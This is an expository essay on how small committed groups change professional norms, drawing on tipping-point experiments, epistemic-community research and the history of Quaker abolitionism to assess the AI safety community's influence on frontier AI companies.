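# How small committed communities change professional norms, and what they have changed at AI companies

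## Professional norms and the communities that tried to change them

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect each other to follow and criticise each other for breaking, whether or not it is law. These norms can change over time. Doctors once ran experiments on patients without asking them, but a doctor who did so today would lose the respect of colleagues. Small, tightly knit groups sometimes cause such changes. In the early 2000s, people worried that advanced AI could do severe harm began to form a network. Its members have tried to change what counts as acceptable conduct at the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Older groups that attempted something similar, from Quaker abolitionists to Cold War physicists, give some idea of what works and how to tell whether it has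 worked.

### Norms, laws, habits and policies

Members of a profession enforce its norms by disapproving of colleagues who break them. A historian who passes off a colleague's idea as her own has usually broken no law, but other historians will think less of her and tell each other so. A speed limit, by contrast, is a law, which the state wrote and the police enforce. A rule that staff hand in travel receipts within thirty days is a company policy, which management can drop at any time and which binds nobody outside the firm. Drinking coffee before reading the morning's email is a habit, and nobody minds if you give it up. These categories overlap. Medical confidentiality, for example, is a norm, a law and a hospital policy.

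In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and hold that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. Norms can be observed because breaking one brings disapproval, and people who break one feel obliged to explain themselves. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines. Disapproval can range from prison to frowns and gossip, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which also points out that people enforce some norms they can hardly put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation.

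Nothing in the definition makes a norm good. Slaveholders thought slavery appropriate, and so did many people who owned no slaves.

The distinction between a norm and a policy matters most in AI, because much of what safety advocates have won consists of company documents. A written policy is evidence of a norm only if people in the field, including those at rival firms, would think worse of a company that abandoned it.

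### What holds a committed group together

A group that wants to change a norm has to hold together while everyone else still follows the old one. Shared belief helps, and so does frequent contact, since people who see each other every week notice when one of them slips. Less obviously, it also helps to require sacrifices from members. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) asked why religious groups with strange requirements and seemingly wasteful prohibitions kept succeeding.

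Iannaccone's answer starts from free-riding. A congregation produces things its members enjoy together, and each member gains more when the others contribute more. That tempts people to take the benefits and leave the work to others, and a church cannot easily tell who is doing so. Requiring a visible sacrifice, such as wearing odd dress or giving up ordinary amusements, deals with the problem indirectly. It deters people who want only the benefits, and those who do join have fewer outside pleasures competing for their time. This removes what Iannaccone calls the "seductive middle-ground", as quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008).

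Two decades later, Iannaccone and three other economists tested the idea without religion. *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) describes a laboratory game in which players split money between a private account and a group pot, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went into the pot. Players could choose their group. In the strictest groups, each dollar a player kept paid out only 55 cents and the other 45 vanished. More than half of the players classed as cooperators accepted a loss of this kind to be grouped with like-minded people, while non-cooperators overwhelmingly refused. Members gave about 85% of their money in the costliest groups, 35% in the middling ones and 15% in the cheapest. Part of that gap arises because a dollar worth 55 cents is less tempting to keep, so the percentages reflect both who joined each group and the incentive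 they faced there.

Strictness also tends to fade. Dilmaghani (2017) observes in *Revisiting sacrifice and stigma* that some churches, generally the older and larger ones, become more easy-going, which the 1992 model does not explain. As a committed group grows, it may lose the strictness that kept its members committed.

### How a group moves other people

Commitment can explain why a group lasts, but the most useful research on how it influences outsiders comes from international relations. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a common policy project. They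 gain influence when officials facing a technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, are unsure what is in their own country's interest and ask the experts to interpret it. If the experts then take posts in ministries and secretariats, their interpretation becomes routine. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American community of this kind with a key role in creating the practice of nuclear arms control. Haas cautions that how far governments follow the experts still depends heavily on who holds power, and a companion study of the economists behind the post-war monetary settlement found that expert agreement was possible only in areas that were not politically contested.

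Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass to adopt a new standard, often by flouting the old one, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences. Once the share of adopters passes a tipping point, a cascade begins, in which others follow for the sake of reputation and belonging. In the last stage, internalisation, people no longer debate the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink give professions a large role in this stage, because training teaches doctors and soldiers what to value as well as how to do the job. Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, some without a domestic campaign. Norms rarely reached the tipping point before a third of states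 had adopted them, but in a later laboratory experiment on small groups, a committed quarter was enough. Finnemore and Sikkink built the model for states, and it applies only loosely to an industry with a handful of leading firms, where one or two companies may make up a third of the total.

### Four groups from history

The Quakers, a small Protestant denomination, first forbade their members to hold slaves and expelled those who would not comply. They then campaigned publicly and were prominent in the society founded in London in 1787 to abolish the British slave trade.

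In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Official rules later replaced this pause, and the National Institutes of Health required its grant recipients to follow them.

Security researchers, many of whom worked on open-source code, often found that software makers ignored their reports of flaws. They began telling the maker privately and publishing the flaw after a set period, even if no fix was ready.

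The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to talk privately about nuclear weapons. The participants spoke for themselves and could raise ideas that official negotiators could not yet discuss.

People worried about AI have tried versions of all four methods. They have also taken jobs at AI companies and protested as employees.

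### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, non-profits and company staff who came together over the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. It began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar concerns into academic philosophy. Much of the recruiting happened on blogs and forums. In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao, a blogger who has known many of the members for nearly twenty years, traces the community to a personal blog called Overcoming Bias in about 2006–07. Some researchers still publish first on LessWrong, a forum from the same circle. The work became more technical in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five engineering problems. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and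 Ethics Research* (2025), these problems put the philosophers' concerns into practical form.

Most of the money has come from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find where a given effort does the most good. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made more than $205 million in grants since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is criticizing a closed circle that its own publisher belongs to.

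In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that the overlapping groups form one epistemic community with members throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. That seems right about values and standards of evidence but doubtful about policy, since the community includes both PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and safety staff at the companies doing that development. Members also disagree about the size of the danger. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many of them, even in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

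The newest count of the AI safety field, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The entries add up to about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 at three government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of the others worked at non-profits, university groups and start-ups. These numbers are rough because they rest largely on estimates from organisations' websites, and probably low because they miss people who do safety work at places without a safety label. The technical list also omits many Chinese groups, including some that openly call their work AI safety, and the policy list gives Anthropic no staff. The numbers are also going out of date quickly,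 since organisers of research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a programme in 2026 alone, though completing one does not guarantee a job in the field.

Close contact and shared sacrifice both help hold a committed group together, and this community has plenty of contact. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and date within the same circle. Sacrifice is harder to find. The field carried a stigma for years, and Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, compared academics' suspicion of it to what one feels towards "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". That stigma has since lifted. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the median technical salary at OpenAI is around five times a doctoral stipend. If Iannaccone is right, a field that pays this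 well will attract people who would never have joined when joining required sacrifice.

Some critics think the change has already gone too far. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that the safety frameworks the community helped to shape were designed internally, without democratic deliberation. Both criticisms assume that the community has had real influence, which needs testing.

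### Four tests of influence

1. *Did anyone adopt the practice?* People can endorse a norm and carry on as before. The United States acknowledged the norm against landmines and kept its mines in Korea.
2. *Did it cost the adopter something?* A company that promises to do what it had already planned has given nothing up. A delayed product or a lost contract is harder to fake, much as a real sacrifice is harder for a half-hearted church member.
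3. *Did it survive pressure?* Keeping a rule is easy while it is convenient. It gets difficult when a rival pulls ahead or a large customer objects.
4. *Would it have happened without the community?* Law, customers or plain self-interest may explain the same change. Haas and his contributors dealt with this by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and by following the same policymakers over time. AI allows few comparisons of that kind, because community members work at most of the leading companies.

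*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a 2018 boycott in which fifty signatories refused to collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean research university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. This looks like adoption of the norm the signatories wanted, but if the centre had never meant to build the weapons, the boycott changed only what KAIST said in public.

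### The groups nobody studies

The tests apply to cases that someone has already noticed, and successes are easier to notice. Suppose a hundred committed groups impose a strict rule on their own members, and five of them go on to change a profession. If historians write only about those five, readers will find the strict rule in every history and conclude that strictness works, although it failed for the other ninety-five groups. Research on epistemic communities is highly vulnerable to this survivorship bias because most of it, as Cross (2013) finds in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, concentrates on groups of scientists and examines single cases.

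A difference in commitment is unlikely to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded and temperance did not, because many of the same people organised all three. Finnemore and Sikkink call temperance a similar and powerful campaign, but it never reached an international tipping point. They suggest that norms protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm, and norms of legal equality, spread across cultures more easily than others. That may be right, but such explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known. Temperance did win national prohibition in the United States in 1920, but the norm did not hold under pressure, and prohibition was repealed in 1933.

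Strictness on its own may have little to do with influence. The cults and communes in Iannaccone's paper are examples of groups that last, and a group can last for generations without changing anything outside itself. The Quakers, the gene-splicing biologists, the security researchers and Pugwash are well known because people credit them with changing something, so their histories can show how a method works but are weak evidence of how often it works. The AI attempts are better evidence of how often methods work, because they are recent enough that the unanswered petitions and abandoned pledges are still on record alongside the successes.

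## How large a committed minority must be to change a convention

Experiments and simulations can estimate how many committed people it takes to make a change. They avoid the survivorship bias of famous histories because researchers choose the size of the minority beforehand and count every failure. Most study conventions, such as driving on the left, which people follow because others do. They leave out the disapproval that enforces a norm. The best-known finding is that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. That number comes from a game in which strangers named a face, and changing the game's rules can move it below 1% or above 50%.

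### Thresholds in a crowd

People often do something only once enough others are doing it. A worker is less likely to lose her job for striking if hundreds strike with her. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of the group they would have to see act before they joined in. At that point, the benefits of joining seem to them to outweigh the drawbacks.

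Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do. Another has a threshold of 1 and will riot once one other person does, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

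Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, the share at the next step is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) equals r. For example, if 60% of a crowd are rioting and 70% have thresholds of 60% or less, 70% will be rioting at the next step.

So silence is weak evidence of what people want. When nobody in a profession objects to a practice, its members may be content, or one more objector may be enough to set off a revolt. A few committed people can therefore matter a great deal if they fill a gap between other people's thresholds. If one more person with a threshold of 0 joined the crowd that stalled, everyone would riot. Thresholds also depend on how exposed people are. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

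### The naming game

In Granovetter's simple model, people who join never leave. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studied opinions that people can easily pick up and drop. It used a version of the naming game, a model of how a population agrees on a word. Each person knows name A, name B or both. At each step, a random speaker says one of the names she knows to a random listener. If the listener already knows that name, both keep only that name. If not, the listener learns it.

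Everyone in the model starts with B except a committed minority, who say A and never change. Someone who knows only B and hears A now knows both. If he hears A again he forgets B, and if he hears B he forgets A. The committed people have an advantage because they can convert others without ever being converted themselves.

In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the tipping point is a committed minority of 9.8%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still know only the old name, and just above it nobody does. Any finite population eventually converts, but below the tipping point the time this takes grows exponentially with the population's size, so a large population will in practice never convert. Above the tipping point, the time grows only with the logarithm of the size.

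Xie and colleagues offer the American civil rights movement as a precedent, since it began shortly after Black Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support because the 10% in their model never waver and spend all their time converting others, and no ethnic group behaves that way.

The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the model's rules. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the tipping point falls to about 7% when only the listener updates. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on these models, gives a range of 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others.

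### Ten groups and one face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with real people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw one photograph of a face. In every round, the software paired players at random, and both typed a name for the face. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only what their partner had typed. They did not know how large the group was, and they were not paid for reaching agreement across it.

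Every group soon settled on a name. Players planted by the researchers then all began typing the same alternative, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the end. The ordinary players could not tell who had been planted.

The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, one group had a planted minority below 25% and the other had one of 25% or more. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in their groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities succeeded. Those of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players, and at 31% everyone switched. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more planted player than the minority that failed.

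The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point for this game is probably between the two. The experiment had only ten groups, but Centola and colleagues had predicted the result beforehand, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Why five percentage points matter so much

The prediction came from a simple model in which each person remembers the last few names she heard from others and says the most common one. With a memory of about 12 names, the model correctly predicted roughly 80% of the players' choices.

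Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, turned the simulation into a formula. Suppose a share C of the group is committed, and a share r of all the names people say are the new one. Each of an ordinary person's 12 memories is then the new name with probability r. She says the new name if it fills more than six of the 12 places, and half the time if it fills exactly six. Call her overall chance of saying it Φ(r). The share of new names in the whole group is then:

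C + (1 − C) × Φ(r)

The group settles when the value of the formula equals r. You can find this point by starting at r = C, calculating the formula, and putting the result back in as r until it stops changing. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, note that this gives the same result as simulating the population.

With 20% committed, an ordinary person has a 1.2% chance of saying the new name, so the new share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.012, or about 20.9%. With 25% committed, her chance is 3.4%, nearly three times as high, and the new share is 27.6%. Repeating the calculation gives:

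| Times through the formula | New name's share, 20% committed | New name's share, 25% committed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 30.1% |
| Resting point | 21.3% | 100% |

The smaller minority wins over fewer than 2% of the others and gets stuck. The larger one gains less than a percentage point at a time through the low thirties, then grows faster because each convert also repeats the new name to other people. Early on, the larger minority could easily have looked stuck too.

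The tipping point depends heavily on how many names each player remembers. The formula gives 11% for a memory of three names, about 24% for 12, and 31% for 25. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a memory of 100 names required about 40%. The tipping point rises towards 50% as memory grows without limit. A player in the experiment had known the old name for a few minutes. A doctor with thirty years of practice has much more experience for a new norm to outweigh, so if the model is any guide, young fields should be easier to change than old ones.

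### Consistency without a reward for agreeing

Players in the naming game had a reason to match each other, and the face had no correct name. Neither condition held in an older experiment, *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969). Groups of six people named the colour of 36 slides, all in shades of blue. Two of the six worked for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four answered green 8.42% of the time. When the two said green 24 times and blue 12 times, the others answered green only 1.25% of the time.

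The wavering pair said green a third less often than the consistent pair but had about 85% less influence, so consistency mattered. Looking back at the experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) report that the minority affected people's private answers as well as what they said in front of others.

Still, the consistent pair made up a third of the group and changed only about one answer in twelve, while a smaller share converted nearly everyone in the naming game. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the different results is that the people looking at slides could see the colour for themselves and gained nothing by agreeing. Professional disputes often involve both questions of fact and the need to agree on a common practice. Whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon is a factual question, so evidence should count for more than persistence, but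 deciding which tests every company should run before a release is partly about agreeing on the same ones.

### No single tipping point

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value". They used groups in which anyone could meet anyone and incentives that strongly favoured agreement, so the threshold should differ in other settings.

Published estimates of the minority size needed run from 3.5% to 40%, according to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. The lowest comes from research on mass campaigns against governments and the highest from research on women in politics. Neither outcome is much like agreeing on a name. Women in a parliament are also not a committed minority as these models define one, since they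 disagree with each other about most things.

The tipping point also depends on who meets whom. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it fell slightly when each person could talk to only ten others, but stayed above 20%. Other models give much lower figures. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulated conversations in groups of two to five, using records of who had met whom at a French high school. In one run, a single committed person converted all 327 people, which shows that such a takeover is possible in the model but not that it is likely.

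Movement can have an even larger effect. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people who copy the majority of their neighbours and remember what those neighbours did before. Committed people needed to be roughly 25% of the population when they stayed where they were, but only about a tenth of that when they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour. The required share rose with longer memories and fell with more time. In many of the settings with movement, the new convention always won eventually.

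This result may not apply to AI researchers, even though they change employers often and could carry habits from one company to another. The simulated movers never adopt the customs of the place they move to, but a researcher who joins a company with looser rules may well adopt its customs, especially if promotion depends on it.

Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge leaving out punishment, values, authority, and any belief about what people ought to do. Those factors make up most of the difference between a professional norm and a convention, so a reformer can't use any of these percentages to work out how many colleagues to recruit.

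### What changes inside a company

Matching on any name in Centola and colleagues' experiment paid the same 10 cents, so the only reason to keep the old name was that others used it. A company, by contrast, may keep an old practice because it makes money. Centola and colleagues simulated something similar but did not test it on people. Each simulated person multiplies the share of recent partners who used a name by what a match on that name pays, and picks the name with the higher result. If 60% of partners used the old name and it pays 1, it scores 0.6. If 40% used a new name and it pays 2, it scores 0.8, so the person switches even though most partners used the old name.

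A committed minority of less than 10% is enough when the new name pays twice as much as the old one. The minority has to be larger when the old name pays more, and the increase can be marginal, as Centola and colleagues describe it, only if the preference for the old name is mild. Under their rule, with a memory of 12, the tipping point is a little over 40% when the old name pays twice as much. When it pays three times as much, the tipping point passes 50%, so no minority can succeed. The 50% upper bound that Wyse and Foxall suggest for the real world holds only if both options are equally attractive. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a related effect in groups of AI language models, where a larger minority was needed to overturn a name the models already tended to favour.

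For a safety practice that costs a company money, changing the payoffs may do more than recruiting supporters. If a law or a demanding customer made the safer option more profitable, it would take far fewer committed people to establish it.

Competition makes a convention harder to change. Granovetter's model fits this case better than the naming game, because companies do not change costly practices as casually as people change names. Suppose five AI companies would each delay a release for extra testing if enough of the others did, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 companies. All five end up delaying. If the second company's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first company delays, and it loses business to the other four. It may then give up, a possibility that Granovetter's simple version leaves out. With so few companies, one board's decision can settle the outcome for the whole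 industry, so the percentage of companies committed to a change means very little.

The share of committed people inside the companies is also hard to establish. The safety staff at four of the leading companies number about 110, a small fraction of the many thousands who work there. Some colleagues in other jobs surely share their views, but a safety job does not make someone committed as these models define it, which means keeping to the new behaviour whatever the consequences for them.

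### Who decides

All these models count the people who choose for themselves, and most treat them as equals. In the naming game, everyone picks a name and no one can overrule anyone else, but executives in a company can overrule researchers. A company might have 1,000 researchers and ten executives who decide when to release a model. If 600 researchers and one executive want outside testing before every release, the supporters are 60% of the researchers but 10% of the people who decide. The company can still release a model without outside testing, even though support among the researchers is far past any tipping point in the literature.

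Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that influence is the product of people's strength (their status, power or ability), their closeness in space or time, and their number. In their account, each extra person adds influence, but less than the one before. They disagreed with Moscovici, who thought that a minority's numbers mattered little and that adding members could even weaken it by making it less consistent.

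Latane and Wolf's evidence included a field experiment at Ohio State University, in which 1,008 people signed "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers on sheets that already had some signatures. A single earlier signature changed the answers of about 20% of those who would otherwise have disagreed. The effect grew with roughly the cube root of the number of signatures, so eight times as many signatures had only about twice the effect. The experiment did not vary the signers' status, but if higher-status people have more influence, as Latane and Wolf argue, a few senior names on a staff petition, such as the one AI company employees signed in 2026, could count for more than hundreds of junior ones.

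Researchers decide for themselves how honestly to write up a test, whether to criticise a colleague who skipped one, and where to work. A cascade among them could change that conduct without an executive's permission. Executives decide on releases and budgets, so researchers' agreement matters there only as far as executives need something from them, most obviously their labour. Researchers who are hard to replace therefore have more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

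## Quaker abolitionists: a rule for members first, then a public campaign

Eighteenth-century Quaker meetings took no votes. The clerk recorded a decision only when those present were united behind it, so a few determined members could delay a change for decades, as slaveholders did. Quakers took 88 years to get from their first written protest against slavery to a rule that members must free their slaves or face expulsion. Parliament abolished the British slave trade 31 years later, after a campaign that Quakers started and that soon spread beyond them. AI companies' written safety policies also begin as rules that a group sets for itself, but the Quakers had an elaborate system for finding out who was breaking theirs.

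### The Germantown protest

Many of Pennsylvania's first Quaker settlers did not object to slavery. When the ship *Isabella* brought 150 Africans to Philadelphia in 1684, local residents bought them within days. Four years later, four Quakers in nearby Germantown wrote what Mueller's *Early Protests* calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They argued from the Golden Rule. They also argued that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy stolen goods, and that a slave was a stolen person.

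The local meeting passed the protest to the quarterly meeting, which found it "of too great a weight" and told the four men to take it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting replied that it should not give a judgment because the question had "so General a Relation to many other Parts" (reprinted in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*). Gerbner reads this as a rejection in *Slavery in the Quaker World*, and finds that only a very small minority of Quakers opposed slavery at the time.

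The paper then disappeared. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, the church's own 1843 history of the subject, reports that a search had failed to find it and that it was feared lost. Nathan Kite published it in a Quaker magazine the next year. The reformers of the 1750s therefore probably made their case without it, but they had other predecessors. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* counts at least fifteen similar statements by 1750, nearly all by Quakers.

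### Queries, visits and disownment

Quakers organised their meetings in four levels. Preparative meetings prepared business for the monthly meetings, which dealt with individual members. Quarterly meetings supervised the monthly ones, and the Yearly Meeting made the rules. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and some places further south.

It used queries to check whether members were obeying. These were written questions about conduct that each meeting answered for the one above it. Most were about matters such as attendance, temperance and care of the poor. From 1743, one asked whether Friends avoided encouraging the import of slaves and buying those imported, so a meeting with a slave-buyer among its members had to admit it in writing or lie.

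When a member broke a rule, the monthly meeting usually sent two Friends to establish the facts and persuade him to correct his conduct, which sometimes took years. If he agreed, he signed a paper condemning what he had done. If he refused, the meeting disowned him by declaring in writing that he was no longer a member. He could appeal to the quarterly meeting and then to the Yearly Meeting.

Disowned Quakers lost their place in business meetings but could still come to worship, and their friends and relatives went on seeing them. Some Anabaptist churches, by contrast, made members shun anyone they had expelled, even a husband or wife. The main purpose of disownment was to show outsiders what Quakers did and did not stand for.

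The rules on slavery tightened slowly, and largely because Friends around Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, kept raising the subject. They sent proposals to the Yearly Meeting in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. In 1715 the Yearly Meeting told members not to import slaves, but also to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another" for keeping them. A norm depends on people criticising those who break it, and here the church forbade that criticism. The Yearly Meeting consulted its local meetings about the 1729 proposal. Several supported tighter rules, but an objection from Chesterfield Monthly Meeting in New Jersey was enough to block the proposal. The Yearly Meeting instead warned members to be "very cautious".

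The minutes that Philadelphia Yearly Meeting reprinted in its history show how far the penalties lagged behind the advice:

| Year | Instruction to members | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Do not encourage the import of more slaves | None |
| 1716 | Avoid buying newly imported slaves | None ("only caution and not censure") |
| 1730 | Be very cautious about buying them | A warning from the monthly meeting |
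| 1755 | Do not import or buy slaves | A report to the monthly meeting, then visits |
| 1758 | Do not import, buy or sell slaves | Exclusion from business meetings and church work |
| 1774 | Do not import, buy, sell or give away slaves | Disownment |
| 1776 | Free the slaves you hold | Disownment |

### Benjamin Lay and the men who ran the meeting

Slaveholders also controlled what Quakers could publish. From 1718, a committee called the Overseers of the Press read members' manuscripts for anything likely to cause disputes. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026) reports that at least five of the committee's seven members owned slaves by the 1740s. It attributes the Quakers' delay in acting against slavery more to this control than to any weakness in the arguments.

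Benjamin Lay, who had been a merchant in Barbados, ignored the committee and in 1737 paid to print his own book, whose title called all slave-keepers apostates. He once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to make Friends think about how little their slaves had to wear. Smithsonian Magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* (2017) recounts how he came to the Yearly Meeting on 19 September 1738 with a sword under his coat and a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red pokeberry juice. He announced that God would shed the blood of those who enslaved others, then ran the sword through the book and splashed the Friends around him with the juice.

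John Kinsey, clerk of the Yearly Meeting and at one time also speaker of the colonial assembly, drafted a minute calling Lay "a disorderly & obstinate Person" and another disavowing his book. Philadelphia Friends disowned Lay. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* attributes this to his published attacks on slaveholding members. Angell's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, a review of Marcus Rediker's biography, reports that the official ground was instead that an English meeting should never have issued the certificate that let Lay transfer his membership. This objection let Friends avoid saying whether he was right about slavery.

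It is hard to tell how much Lay's protests achieved, since the rules barely changed for years afterwards. Most Pennsylvania Quakers owned no slaves, but Lay wrote that some of them kept quiet because they liked being guests in rich slaveholders' houses. If he was right, the meeting was like Granovetter's stalled crowd, and many members might have objected if enough others had done so first.

### Woolman, Benezet and the sanctions of 1758

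John Woolman was a gentler critic. In 1742 his employer in New Jersey asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but told his employer and the buyer that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. According to Kaharas in *Some Considerations*, Woolman drafted an essay on the subject in 1746 but didn't take it to the Overseers of the Press until 1754. By then Anthony Benezet, another opponent of slavery, was one of the overseers who approved it, according to Annapolis Friends Meeting (2023). The same year the Yearly Meeting issued its own letter asking how people who preached universal love could buy prisoners of war. Later writers have attributed the letter to both men.

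Woolman did much of his antislavery work in other people's houses. When he stayed with slaveholders, he insisted on paying for the work their slaves did for him. In 1756 a dying neighbour asked him to write a will leaving a slave to one of the man's children. Woolman declined and persuaded him to free the slave instead.

In the summer of 1758, several prominent Friends bought slaves in defiance of the rules. At the Yearly Meeting that September, some members proposed punishing only future buyers, and others proposed waiting for God to open a way. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) credits Woolman with ending the argument by telling them, "It is not a time for delay."

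The meeting urged all slaveholders to free their slaves and sent Woolman and three others to visit them. It barred from business meetings anyone who went on importing, buying or selling slaves, and it refused their donations for the poor. Monthly meetings still could not disown a member for keeping the slaves he already had. Lay, who was 76 and no longer a member, said "I can now die in peace" when he heard the news, and he died the following winter.

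Woolman's speech came at a good moment. Two years earlier, the Quakers, who were pacifists, had given up control of Pennsylvania's government because of war on the frontier. Many of them saw the war as a judgment from God, and in the 1758 minute the meeting told slaveholders to think about the bloodshed around them. Woolman had been making the same case for years, and it may have succeeded this time only because his audience was frightened.

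### New opinions or new leaders

In *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), the historian Jean Soderlund identified which of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves, to find out whether the change came from slaveholding leaders changing their minds or from other people replacing them. Slaveholders were a majority of the leaders early in the century and a small minority by the later 1750s. Much of that shift happened because new leaders replaced old ones. Robert Jordan, a slaveholding minister whom Lay had attacked in print, died in 1742. Kinsey, almost certainly a slaveholder, died in 1750, and it then emerged that he had embezzled from the public loan office he ran. Angell describes the men who took their places as younger and more open to anti-slavery views.

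Turnover does not explain why the new leaders were different. Opinion among ordinary Friends seems to have been changing too. In Woolman's township, four of the six slaveholders who died in the 1740s freed at least one person. That is a small number, but they acted before the church required it. Most likely, ordinary members' opinions changed first, and policy followed once the men able to block it had died. If so, the Quakers' example is hard to copy, because the change in policy depended on opponents dying.

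The 1758 penalty also worked only on Quakers who cared about their standing in the meeting. Sottile argues in *The Act of Manumission* that wealthy Quakers who had just lost their political power cared a great deal about this, while artisans, who had no church office to lose and often depended on a slave's labour, held out longer. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the wills Sottile uses do not record anyone's religion.

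### Freeing the slaves

By 1774 the Yearly Meeting had more or less stopped its members from trading in slaves. In 1776 it told monthly meetings to disown anyone who still refused to free the people they held, and changed the query to cover holding slaves as well as buying them. New England Friends had made the same rule five or six years earlier.

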